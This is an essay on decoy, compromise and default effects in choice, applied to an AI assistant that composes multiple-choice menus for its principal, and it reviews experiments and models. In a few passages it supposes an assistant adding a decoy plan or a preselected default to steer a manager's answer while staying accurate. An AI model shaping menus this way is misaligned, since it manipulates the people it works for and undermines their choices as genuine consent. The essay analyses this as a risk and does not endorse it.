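# Decoy, compromise and default effects when an AI system composes the menu of options

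## How the options on a menu can change what is chosen

People's choices depend partly on which options they see together. In a decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than another on the list makes people more likely to choose that other option. In a compromise effect, people choose an option more often because it is now in the middle of a range. In a default effect, more people end up with an option because it takes effect unless they change it. Most research on these effects is about shoppers and savers, but they also matter when an AI system asks questions of the people it works for, because the system writes the possible answers as well as the question.

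Suppose a small company has told an AI assistant to move its customer records to a new database. The company is the assistant's principal, the person or organisation it acts for and whose answer it seeks. The assistant finds a dozen workable plans. One would finish in a day but take the records offline for eight hours, while another would take ten days with only two hours offline. The assistant has to ask which plan the company wants, and since few people will read through twelve, it shows two or three. It may also preselect one so that work can continue if no reply comes. AI assistants already ask questions like this in ordinary software work. For example, the AI developer Anthropic documents a tool that its model Claude uses to ask users multiple-choice questions when a task has several valid approaches.

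Here, a menu means everything the principal sees: the options, their order, their labels and any preselected answer. The assistant makes three decisions when it writes one. It decides which plans to include, which can create a decoy effect. It decides where each plan falls in the range shown, which can create a compromise effect, since a plan that looks moderate on one list may be the most extreme on another. It also decides the default, which is what happens if the principal does nothing. If the assistant preselects no answer, the menu requires an active choice, and work is on hold until the principal picks. The three decisions overlap somewhat, because including a thirty-day plan with no time offline also changes what counts as the middle.

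### The three effects

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, use bicycles to explain the decoy effect, and the figures here are invented to illustrate their example. Suppose a shop sells a 7-kilogram bicycle for $2,000 and an 11-kilogram one for $900. Neither dominates the other, because the first is lighter and the second is cheaper. The shop then adds an 8-kilogram bicycle for $2,300. The 7-kilogram bicycle dominates it because it is both lighter and cheaper, but the 11-kilogram bicycle does not, because it is heavier.

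The 7-kilogram bicycle is the target, the option that the change to the menu should favour. The $900 bicycle is its competitor and the newcomer is the decoy. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, called an option like the newcomer asymmetrically dominated because at least one option on the menu dominates it and at least one other does not. A decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect, is an increase in the target's share when the decoy is added. If the target's share falls instead, the result is a repulsion effect. For the company with the database, a plan taking fourteen days with three hours offline would be a decoy for the ten-day plan, and an assistant could easily list it just to be thorough.

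In the compromise effect, an option is chosen more often when a new option puts it in the middle of the range. The effect does not require a dominated option. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, illustrate it with two cars. One costs $20,000 and gets 30 miles per gallon, and the other costs $25,000 and gets 35. The $25,000 car becomes the middle option if a dealer adds a $30,000 car that gets 40 miles per gallon, and the $20,000 car does if the dealer instead adds a $15,000 car that gets 25. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, call the tendency behind the effect extremeness aversion.

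In a compromise effect, adding a new top-of-the-range car takes proportionally more buyers from the car at the far end than from the middle car. This is surprising because the new car ought to take most of its buyers from the middle car, which is nearest to it and was probably the choice of the people who care most about fuel economy. Simonson and Tversky argue that, under plausible conditions, the middle car must lose proportionally more if each buyer has fixed values and picks the car they value most.

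Defaults affect choices without changing the list of options. The reference entry *Default (option/setting)* describes them as preset courses of action that take effect if the person specifies nothing. For example, an office printer set to double-sided printing will print that way until somebody changes the setting. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) focuses on behaviour, stating that people become more likely to select an option when it is preselected. Both descriptions are needed because a person can end up with the default either by agreeing with it or by never looking at the setting, and the recorded outcome is the same. To measure a default effect, researchers keep the options the same and compare choices under one preselection with choices under another, or under an active choice.

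### Regularity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Any new option that people choose has to take its share from somewhere, so a change in shares is not in itself a sign that the menu has swayed anyone. Choice theorists use two principles as baselines. Regularity holds that adding an option never raises the share of people choosing an existing one. In the notation of Huber and colleagues, if a menu *A* is part of a larger menu *B*, then for every option *x* in *A*

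Pr(*x*; *A*) ≥ Pr(*x*; *B*).

The independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, asks for more. It holds that the ratio between two options' shares does not depend on what else is on the menu. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, give the version that the psychologist Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. For options *a* and *b*, and any menu *S* that contains both,

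P(*a* | {*a*, *b*}) / P(*b* | {*a*, *b*}) = P(*a* | *S*) / P(*b* | *S*).

Take a hundred people who split evenly between a competitor and a target. A comparable hundred see the same two options plus a decoy. Here are two ways their choices might fall, both invented:

| Menu | Competitor | Target | Decoy | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50 | 50 | – | 50.0% |
| Decoy added, almost nobody takes it | 45 | 53 | 2 | 54.1% |
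| Decoy added, some people take it | 42 | 48 | 10 | 53.3% |

If the competitor and the target each have a 50% share before a decoy is added, and the shares then become 45% for the competitor, 53% for the target and 2% for the decoy, the result violates regularity because the target's share has risen. It also violates IIA, under which the competitor and target would have kept their one-to-one ratio and fallen to 49% each. Shares of 42%, 48% and 10% violate only IIA. Both original options have lost share, which is consistent with regularity, but the competitor has lost eight points and the target two. Under IIA, both would have fallen to 45%.

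The absolute share of the target is its share among all choosers, which is 53% in one case and 48% in the other. Its relative share is its share among those who chose either the target or the competitor, which is 53 out of 98 and 48 out of 90. Katsimpokis and colleagues match absolute share to tests of regularity and relative share to tests of IIA. Confusing the two measures is easy and can hide an important difference. The relative shares are almost the same, at 54.1% and 53.3%, but the target's absolute share rose three points in one case and fell two in the other. If nobody takes the decoy, the two measures are equal, and Huber and colleagues point out that any change in the split then technically violates regularity. Their result is interesting because they predicted the direction of the change.

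The difference also affects what one can infer about individuals. If the two groups really are alike, a 45/53/2 split means that at least three people in a hundred took the target who would have taken the competitor from the shorter menu. A 42/48/10 split does not require anyone to have switched between the competitor and the target, because eight people may have left the competitor for the new option and two may have left the target. Simonson and Tversky note that differences in taste can shift relative shares even when every person picks what they value most, although regularity must still hold in the totals. Differences in taste fit best as an explanation when somebody could sensibly want the new option, such as the $30,000 car. If the new option is plainly dominated, the ten people who took it presumably did not notice that it was.

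IIA can fail even when a person feels no differently about the options. In the standard example, a traveller is equally likely to go to work by car or by blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. The car should keep its 50% share, while the two buses should get 25% each. The ratio of car to blue bus therefore changes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Rieskamp and colleagues use this example to show why economists built models of choice that relax IIA. The example does not violate regularity, which is why a violation of regularity is a more striking finding.

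Luce's ratio version of IIA implies regularity, so any choices that break regularity also break the ratio version. If the ratio between two options is fixed, an option's share on the longer menu is its share of the pair multiplied by the fraction of choosers who still pick one of the pair, and that fraction cannot exceed one. Rieskamp and colleagues state that neither principle implies the other, but they are referring to a weaker version of IIA, the one psychologists have mostly tested, which requires only that the order of two options stay the same. A move from 60/40 to 56/42/2 keeps the order but breaks regularity, because the second option's share rises. If 60 of a hundred travellers take the bus and 40 drive, and a red bus then splits the riders 30/30, the order of car and blue bus flips, but regularity holds because neither option's share rises.

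Simonson and Tversky note that a compromise effect need not violate regularity, since the added extreme option is competitive and often receives a fair number of choices. The effect is therefore usually measured by relative share. Neither principle covers the default effect, because both concern what happens when the set of options changes.

Many recent experiments show the two original options only on three-option menus, one with a decoy aimed at the first option and one with a decoy aimed at the second, so that the number of options cannot explain the result. Each original option is the target on one menu, so if the menu has no effect, the target's relative share averages 50% over the two. Regularity can still be checked indirectly. It implies that neither option has a larger share with a decoy present than it would have if the two were shown alone. Their shares would then add up to 100%,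 so the two target shares cannot add up to more than that. Target shares of 53% on both menus add up to 106% and violate regularity, while shares of 48% add up to 96% and are compatible with it.

Pooling choices from both menus before calculating the target's share can make an effect appear where there is none. Katsimpokis and colleagues imagine a participant who picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, then 10 and 15 times on the other. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, meaning no effect. Pooling the choices first gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. They list a number of published studies that pooled choices this way.

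### When the answer authorises an action

Asking people what they want is one of the simplest safeguards on an AI system that acts for them. When an assistant is unsure which plan a company wants, it stops, shows the options and carries out the one the company picks. That choice then serves as permission, and perhaps later as evidence of who was responsible. Treating the choice this way assumes that it came from the company's own priorities.

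Menu effects can weaken that assumption without any lie or pressure. The manager at the company might see the one-day, ten-day and fourteen-day plans and pick ten days. Every figure would be accurate, and the manager would choose freely and mean the answer. But if the assistant had shown only the one-day and ten-day plans, an equally reasonable menu, the same manager might have said one day. The record of the exchange would look equally good in both cases. The result is also the same whether the assistant added the weak fourteen-day plan to steer the manager or because it was next on the list.

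An answer that varies with the menu is not necessarily mistaken. Huber and colleagues retell an example from earlier work about a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If a more expensive dish is added, the dish that used to be the most expensive becomes eligible. Its chance of being chosen rises, which violates regularity even though the diner's rule is coherent. A manager may have a similar rule about the most expensive plan. Menus can also be informative, because someone who doesn't know what database migrations usually involve can learn something from the range of options. Rieskamp and colleagues regard many of these dependencies as reasonable responses to the environment. But even a reasonable dependence on the menu can mislead an assistant that wants to know what its principal prefers. If the range on the menu misrepresents the range of workable plans, the manager's sensible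 rule will produce an answer that fits the menu better than it fits the situation.

How much this matters depends on how often answers change. In the invented figures above, only three people in a hundred need to have switched to produce the breach of regularity. An effect of that size would rarely decide a given principal's answer, though it could add up over millions of questions. Researchers disagree about how large the real effects are, and Spektor and colleagues describe settings in which the decoy and compromise effects disappear or reverse.

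Laboratory experiments can isolate an option's effect by changing only that option, but they often use imaginary products and put little at stake. Market data and retirement-savings records show what people do with their own money, but causes are harder to identify because sellers and employers rarely vary a menu in such a controlled way. Studies of algorithms and AI systems that select the options most closely match the assistant's situation, but they are the newest and most limited part of the evidence.

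## Models of why the menu matters

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the manager might pick the ten-day plan only when the menu also lists the weaker fourteen-day one. The extra plan may change how good the other figures look, give her a reason to choose one plan, or change which plans she spends time comparing. She may also infer from it something about what companies usually need, in which case letting the menu influence her could be sensible. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the layout, the time available or her trust in the assistant changes.

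### Judging each figure against the average

People may judge a figure by how it compares with the others on the menu. Psychologists call this relative coding, or normalisation. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, propose a version in which a person compares each figure with the menu's average for that attribute, runs the difference through an S-shaped curve, and adds up the results. If both attributes matter equally and the curve has a slope of 10, an option with figures *x*₁ and *x*₂ scores

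1 / (1 + e^(−10(*x*₁ − *m*₁))) + 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*x*₂ − *m*₂))),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages. Take options A = (0.5, 0.7) and B = (0.7, 0.5), with higher figures better. Both averages are 0.6 and the options tie. Now add a decoy, C = (0.7, 0.4), which B dominates and A does not. The averages move to 0.633 and 0.533, and the scores change:

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Score |
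|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the decoy | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| B, without the decoy | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| A, with the decoy | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| B, with the decoy | 0.66 | 0.42 | 1.08 |
| C, the decoy | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The decoy's poor value on the second attribute makes both A and B look better on that attribute, but B gains more because its 0.5 is now close to the average, where the curve is steepest. A's 0.7 was already far enough above the average for the curve to flatten. If the curve were a straight line, A and B would gain the same amount and stay tied.

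The model makes each option's share of choices proportional to e^(τ × score), so people pick the top-scoring option more reliably when τ is higher. With τ at 20, A gets 36%, B 63% and the decoy 1%, which violates regularity because B had only 50% before the decoy was added. With τ at 5, A gets 39%, B 45% and the decoy 16%, which violates only IIA. Regularity can therefore hold in an experiment even though the decoy has distorted people's judgements, because their choices are noisy.

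The same formula predicts a repulsion effect when the new option is better than the target. Adding (0.8, 0.5), which dominates B but not A, gives A a score of 0.95 and B 0.92. Whether the formula predicts a compromise effect depends on where the curve is centred. With the centre at the average, adding an extreme option at (0.9, 0.3) gives all three options a score of 1.00. Moving the centre to 0.05 below the average gives the middle option 1.24 and the two extremes 1.11, but moving it above the average gives the middle option the lowest score. On this account, the compromise effect should vary more from person to person than the decoy effect does.

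Dumbalska and colleagues tested the model by asking people to estimate the rents of 250 houses and then rank sets of three houses by value for money. Two houses in each set had fixed positions on a ten-by-ten grid of quality and price, while the third could fall anywhere on it. Among the 189 people in the analysis, the third house typically shifted preferences between the other two by about 3 to 5%. Superior houses produced the predicted repulsion effect. The model also predicted that people with larger compromise effects would show stronger attraction effects from inferior houses than repulsion effects from superior ones, and the correlation was 0.57.

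These results support relative coding in general more than they support this formula, because two other formulas fitted the data about equally well. One of them, from *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), compares an option with each rival and adds up *x* / (*x* + *y*) over all rivals and attributes, where *x* is the option's figure on an attribute and *y* is the rival's. In the example, it also puts B ahead once the decoy is added, though only by 2.056 to 2.053. When the extreme option replaces the decoy, it gives the middle option a narrow lead without any adjustment.

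People may instead weigh differences by the range of figures on the menu. The decoy stretches the second attribute's range from 0.2 to 0.3, so A's lead of 0.2 on that attribute looks smaller. *A test of attribute normalization via a double decoy effect* (Daviet and Webb, 2023) tests this idea's prediction that a second decoy inside the existing range should change nothing. If people instead compare figures with the average, a second decoy at (0.7, 0.45) should widen B's lead over A from about 0.03 to 0.04. The range version already has some evidence against it. It fitted the house data worse, and Simonson and Tversky cite earlier experiments in which widening the range had no significant effect.

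### Finding a reason to choose

A person who cannot decide which attribute matters more may choose whatever is easiest to justify. Simonson (1989) argues in *Choice Based on Reasons* that a decoy supplies a justification, because anyone can see that the target beats it, whatever their tastes. The advantage of a middle option is that it is the least likely to be badly wrong when the chooser doesn't know what other people will want.

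If this is right, both effects should grow when people expect to defend their choices. Simonson had 372 students choose among products. He promised some of them confidentiality and told the others that their classmates would see and evaluate their choices. In one problem, students chose between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 one rated 75. The cheaper beer had a 31% share on this two-option menu, 43% when the menu included a third beer that it dominated, and 19% when the more expensive beer dominated the third. Across the beer and car problems, this swing averaged 17 percentage points more among the students who expected to justify their choices.

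The evidence is weaker for the compromise effect. Options gained an average of 17.5 points from being in the middle, but expecting to justify the choice added only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A pilot with 147 students had found a clearer difference. The decoy result is also uneven, since expecting to justify the choice made much more difference for the more expensive beer than for the cheaper one. When the more expensive beer was the target, 87% of the students who expected to explain themselves chose it, against 67% of the others. When the cheaper beer was the target, the figures were 44% and 42%. Simonson suggests that many students expected their classmates to approve of the better beer.

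*Context Effects without Context* (2005) suggests that people may also choose an option because its scores are evenly balanced. The need to justify a choice changed the decoy-type and compromise-type effects by different amounts depending on how balanced the options were. An assistant's principal may often be in the position of Simonson's second group. If the company records who approved the database plan, the manager has a reason to prefer a plan that looks easy to defend.

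### Losses and exchange rates

Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect through loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They treat an option's advantages over the other options as gains and its disadvantages as losses. Suppose the menu again contains A, B and the extreme option (0.9, 0.3), and disadvantages count double. A has advantages of 0.2 and 0.4 over its two rivals and disadvantages of the same sizes, so its total is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The extreme option gets the same total. B, in the middle, differs from each rival by only 0.2 on each attribute, so its total is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. B therefore wins even though the person has no liking for moderation as such.

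People seem to avoid some disadvantages more than others. In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one split the choices 51% to 49%. When a $64.99 player was added, the cheapest fell to 9% while the most expensive fell only to 43%. People avoided the lowest quality much more than the highest price. Simonson and Tversky speculate that this is because quality is the goal of a purchase and price only a means to it. An assistant that adds a middle plan might similarly draw far more choices from one end of the range than from the other.

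They explain the decoy effect by trade-off contrast. People judge a trade-off between two attributes by the exchange rates they see elsewhere, and a decoy offers a bad rate that makes the target's look good. The rates can also come from earlier choices. In one experiment, participants chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. Everyone's last two choices were the same, and in both an extra coupon meant giving up $10. Among people whose earlier choices had priced a coupon at $5, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen $15.

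A coupon was worth the same to participants whichever prices they had seen earlier, so it is hard to see how those prices could have been useful information. Tversky and Simonson later proposed a formal model in *Context-Dependent Preferences* that includes both the effect of earlier options and comparisons within the current menu. Trade-off contrast implies that when an assistant asks several questions in a row, the first menu can affect the answer to the second, even if the second menu is unobjectionable.

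### Where attention goes

The effects may instead depend on which options people spend time comparing. In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues propose a model in which a person compares two options on one attribute at a time. Preference for the better option rises in proportion to the difference between them, and preference for the other falls by the same amount. The person chooses an option when preference for it reaches a threshold.

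With A, B and the decoy C from the first example, the comparisons between A and B cancel out, so only those with C matter. B is 0.1 better than C on the second attribute and equal on the first. A is 0.3 better on the second and 0.2 worse on the first. Multiplying each difference by the time spent on it gives the average change in preference. The times here come from the formulas that Trueblood and colleagues use, e^(−5*d*) when similar options take longer and log(1 + 5*d*) when dissimilar ones do, where *d* is the size of the difference:

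| Time spent on each comparison | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Longer for similar options | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Longer for dissimilar options | +0.14 | +0.04 |

In this model, a decoy effect appears if people spend longer on similar options, perhaps because those are harder to tell apart, and a repulsion effect appears if they spend longer on dissimilar ones. The compromise effect arises because preference for the middle option fluctuates more, so it reaches the threshold first more often, even though no option gains on average.

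Trueblood and colleagues tried to steer attention directly. Participants chose among three businesses that two financial advisers had rated. Before each choice, one group identified the most similar pair of ratings from each adviser and the other identified the least similar pair. The target's relative share was 55% in the first group and 47% in the second. The decoy effect disappeared in the second group, but the evidence that it reversed was weak, since the 95% interval ran from 42% to 51%. In a separate experiment on the compromise effect, the shares were 62% and 56%. The model had predicted a reversal in the second group, so this result counts against it.

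The layout may explain part of the failure. In the second group, the compromise effect was strong (65%) when the middle option was also in the middle row of the table, and nearly absent when it was in the top or bottom row. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found a similar pattern in older data from 75 people who had to pick the largest of three rectangles. The target's relative share was 63% when the rectangles were in the order decoy, target, competitor, and 37% when the order was decoy, competitor, target. Spektor and colleagues also report that, with ordinary tables, people show a compromise effect when the options are in rows and the opposite effect when the same figures are in columns. Loss aversion and relative coding do not predict this reversal, because the figures are identical in both tables.

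### Learning from the menu

Menus often contain information, but the explanations so far treat their influence as a distortion or shortcut. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, describes a fully rational rule that produces a compromise effect. According to the summary in *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, people are unsure how much of an attribute they want but know better how they compare with others, so they use the menu to work out what others want and place themselves accordingly. The manager may have no idea how many hours offline is reasonable, but know that her company is fairly typical. If the plans on the menu cover what companies usually need, the middle one is a good guess.

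In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) extends the argument to sellers. Buyers can learn something about what suits them from the range of products on sale, so it is rational for them to respond to it. That response gives sellers a way to influence buyers through the products they offer, and a reason to do so. A firm may add what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality.

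Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of these effects comes from what people infer from the menu. They asked people where they thought the available products stood in the market and calculated the effect those beliefs alone would produce. For the products they tested, inference accounted for up to two-thirds of the average effect.

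Menu effects probably don't arise only because people learn about the market from the options they see. Simonson and Tversky had participants study five microwave ovens before choosing among some of them. The share of one Panasonic oven rose from 43% to 60% when the menu also included a larger Panasonic with a much smaller discount. Everyone had already seen the larger oven, so they learned nothing new about the market from seeing it on the menu. Simonson and Tversky also found a compromise effect with cameras using this procedure. They also describe an unpublished study of gambles in which participants knew all the probabilities and payoffs and played the gamble they chose. Gambles were 17% more popular when they dominated another gamble on the menu.

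If people rely on menus because they don't know their own tastes, experience with the options should weaken the effects too. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose among jobs that involved counting circles or squares and then do the jobs they had chosen. Menu effects remained but unexpectedly reversed, so that targets lost share. Simulations suggested that the reversal could come from noise in how people represent the figures or from sensitivity to disadvantages. The results fit poorly with a pure inference account, but they don't clearly support the usual alternatives either.

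If people infer what they need from the menu, an AI assistant's menu influences them more when they trust the assistant. Suppose the manager guesses that the company can tolerate six hours offline, and the middle plan on the menu allows two. If she treats these as independent, imprecise estimates of the same thing, her best estimate is a weighted average, and the menu should get more weight the more accurate she thinks it is. Giving it a quarter of the weight leads to five hours, and giving it three quarters leads to three. So a principal who believes that the assistant fitted the menu to her has good reason to follow it.

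Whether this harms her depends on how the assistant wrote the menu. If it studied when customers use the database, moving from six hours to three may correct a bad guess. If it listed the first three workable plans it found, she has halved a better estimate for no good reason. Because she gives the menu three quarters of the weight, her answer mostly reflects what the assistant put there, so the assistant would be wrong to treat it as strong independent evidence of what she wants.

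### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest test of inference would be to show everyone the same plans and vary only what they believe about the menu's origin. Researchers would tell some participants that the assistant had studied their company, and others that it had drawn the plans at random. If inference is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear in the second group and be largest among people who trust the assistant most. Relative coding and loss aversion predict no difference between the groups, since both see the same figures. If the effect is smaller in the second group but does not disappear, the size of the reduction would roughly measure how much inference contributes.

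Options that people can see but cannot choose can also affect their choices. In an experiment by Simonson, 43% of people chose a 14-hour calculator battery over a 12-hour one that was less likely to corrode. The share rose to 60% when the list included an out-of-stock 16-hour battery, and fell to 34% when it included an unavailable 10-hour battery instead. Nobody could buy the extra battery, so it cannot have caused the shift by taking buyers from the battery most like it. The shift fits relative coding, reasons, loss aversion and inference equally well. An assistant that mentions a plan only to say that it is impossible may still change which plan the user chooses.

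Time limits are harder to interpret. Spektor and colleagues report that deadlines weaken both the decoy and compromise effects. This fits explanations in which people build up comparisons or look for reasons, and it seems to count against the idea that the distortion happens as soon as someone reads the figures. But Dumbalska and colleagues found much the same pattern in fast and slow choices when people set their own pace. Deadlines may also make people answer more randomly, which would shrink the effects under any of these explanations. The failures to replicate the decoy effect with realistic products are also hard to interpret, because people could have missed the decoy or noticed it without being affected.

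### Why people keep a default

A preselected answer can influence people in at least three ways. The simplest is that changing it takes effort, which people may avoid or put off. The manager may not have read the message before the assistant went ahead, or may have delayed the decision because changing the plan meant looking up information. If so, the default effect should shrink when changing the answer takes less work, and it should not matter who set the default. Economists have used savings records to estimate how burdensome opting out would have to be to explain people's behaviour.

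The manager may also infer that the default is a recommendation, and that the assistant preselected the ten-day plan because it suits companies like hers. If so, letting her change the plan with one click would do little to weaken the default's effect, but the effect should disappear if she learns that the assistant preselected a plan at random. People who know the subject well should also be less affected, since they have less to learn from the assistant's opinion.

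Finally, the default can become the reference point from which people count gains and losses. Simonson and Tversky list status quo bias among the effects that loss aversion explains. Suppose the manager values finishing nine days sooner at 10 and avoiding six extra hours offline at 8. With nothing preselected, she prefers the one-day plan. If the ten-day plan is the default and losses count double, switching means a gain of 10 and a loss of 16, so she keeps the default. This can happen even if she reads everything carefully, switching takes no extra work, and she doesn't believe the assistant knows best.

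An experiment could separate the three explanations of default effects (effort, endorsement and the reference point) by changing one thing at a time. Adding steps to switching would test effort. Labelling a plan as recommended without preselecting it would test endorsement. The assistant could isolate the reference point by preselecting a plan at random, telling users that the choice was random, and requiring one click either to keep the plan or to change it.

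## Laboratory experiments on adding a dominated option

In most experiments on the decoy effect, people read a short table with two figures for each option and say which they would choose. Researchers can produce the effect fairly reliably this way, but they have had much less success with products that people can see, taste or already know. An assistant that lists database plans by days of work and hours offline is also presenting a table of figures, so the failures with real products give little reason to think its users would be unaffected.

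### The original experiment

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets. Every option had two attributes. For beer, the students knew only the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind tasting. One brand cost $1.80 and scored 50, and the other cost $2.60 and scored 70. With the cheaper beer as the target, the decoy could go in four places. The last column shows how much the target gained, on average across all six categories, from a decoy in the equivalent place.

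| How the decoy differs from the target | Price | Quality | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Higher price and lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Overall, the target gained about 9 percentage points, and its share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. A much worse decoy helped the target no more than a slightly worse one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that decoys work by widening the range of figures. The gains ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions, but only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so the differences between categories may be mostly noise.

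Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. In 69 cases a student switched from the target to the competitor once the decoy was gone, and in 40 cases a student switched the other way. If students switched 40 times in each direction for no particular reason, the decoy accounts for the other 29 switches, about 5% of the 552 pairs of answers. Huber and colleagues think this comparison understates the effect, because some students probably just repeated their earlier answers.

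They also wanted to test for the effect in actual purchases, and suggested adding an overpriced camel-hair jacket to a shop's range or decoys to a mail-order catalogue. Researchers eventually looked for decoys in sales data, but for three decades most of them showed participants the options as tables of numbers.

### Figures, wheels and photographs

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether presenting the options in tables caused the effect. They described the same options to some people with figures and to others with pictures. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which has both worse odds and a smaller prize than the riskier gamble. Some participants read the odds as percentages, while others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. A second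 experiment, with 791 people, used prizes of $12 and $33 and a decoy with the same odds as the riskier gamble but a $30 prize.

A similar experiment used televisions. Some of the 240 students saw quality ratings, and others saw photographs of the picture on the screen. One television cost $503 and was rated 8.0, the target cost $350 and was rated 5.5, and the decoy cost $339 and was rated 3.5. The decoy was not strictly dominated because it was $11 cheaper than the target.

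| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | Figures | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, large prizes | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Figures | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Figures | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

The decoy had a large effect when the odds were shown as numbers. If the groups were alike, adding it led at least 14 in 100 people to choose the big risky gamble instead of the safe one. When the odds were shown as wheels, the decoy had almost no effect, even though people evidently understood the wheels. They rarely chose the decoy, and in a third experiment they estimated the odds on the wheels at 71% and 28% on average, when the true odds were 73% and 28%. This removes one of the usual doubts about a failed decoy, that people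 missed it.

In the gamble experiments, the two formats gave nearly the same shares when the decoy was present (28% and 26% in one experiment, 37% and 35% in the other). They differed mainly without the decoy, when the wheel made the risky gamble 10 to 13 points more popular. Perhaps a 28% chance looks discouraging as a number until there is a worse option beside it, while a circle with more than a quarter of its area shaded looks like a fair chance. The wheel would then have already removed the reluctance that the decoy would otherwise have reduced. The television results don't fit this explanation, since the two formats were 20 points apart without the decoy and 22 points apart, in the other direction, with it.

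Frederick and colleagues suggest that people need numbers to make the comparisons behind the decoy effect. People can't work out the price of an extra unit of picture quality from two photographs, for example. Results were mixed when people supplied their own numbers. Guessing the odds before choosing a gamble did not restore the effect, but rating the photographs before choosing a television restored it slightly, with the target's share rising from 34% to 41%.

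A picture and a number may not convey the same quality, which complicates all these comparisons. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge this. In an experiment with orange juice, they asked people to score verbal descriptions that an earlier study had paired with ratings of 70, 50 and 30. Only 10% gave scores within ten points of all three ratings.

Frederick and colleagues found a decoy effect in four of five tests with purely numeric options, and in two of five where figures came with a picture, a description or direct experience. They found none in the 27 tests where at least one attribute had no figure. (The count leaves out the wheel and photograph versions in the table above, which also showed no decoy effect.) Nineteen of the 27 used everyday choices such as fruit, popcorn, hotel rooms and films, with 68 to 681 people in each.

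"No effect" here means that adding the decoy did not raise the target's absolute share. Frederick and colleagues counted everyone who chose the decoy as if they had chosen the competitor, so they were testing for a violation of regularity and would not have detected a change in relative share alone. In six related tests, people chose between servers that differed in image quality and download time. With the decoy added, the target's combined share went from 40% to 41%, the competitor's fell from 60% to 51%, and 8% chose the decoy. The target's share relative to the competitor therefore rose from 40% to 45%. This could be chance, but a researcher who looked only at relative shares might have reported a small effect in the expected direction.

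### The magazine subscription

The best-known decoy is probably a print-only magazine subscription for $125, offered alongside web access alone and a combined print and web subscription that also costs $125. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan reported in 2004 that 72% of 29 MBA students chose the combined subscription when they saw all three options, compared with 43% of 30 students who did not see the print-only offer. Dan Ariely opens his bestseller *Predictably Irrational* with a version in which the share rises from 32% to 84% when the print-only offer is added.

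Frederick and colleagues tested the effect of adding a print-only offer to a subscription menu on 515 people at a picnic. Half of them chose from the original menus, and the share choosing the combined subscription fell from 26% to 23% when the print-only offer was added. The other half could also decline to buy, and the share rose from 14% to 15%. In an online survey of 2,003 people, it fell from 25% to 21%. Even the relative share, a measure more likely to show an effect, rose only from 24.8% to 25.6% in that survey.

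The replications used much larger samples than the original, which had about 30 students in each group. With groups that small, its gap of 29 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 5 points to more than 50. But the replications were not exact repeats. About three quarters of the picnickers and web users preferred the web-only subscription to begin with, whereas the MBA students had split 57 to 43. Also, 18% of the web users chose print alone, so either they were clicking at random or they did not regard it as a bad offer.

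The other replications had similar results. Simonson and Tversky had found that 36% of people chose a Cross pen over $6, and 46% did when a cheap Bic pen was also on offer. In a replication with 518 picnickers, adding the Bic lowered the Cross pen's share from 33% to 30% with one wording and from 38% to 32% with another. However, the picnickers' choices were hypothetical, while some of the original participants received what they chose.

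Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five at most, so 11 is some evidence that the effect exists. But it is significantly fewer than their studies had the statistical power to find if the effect were generally present. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect substantially smaller, which agrees with the results for wheels and photographs.

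### Weak preferences and obvious dominance

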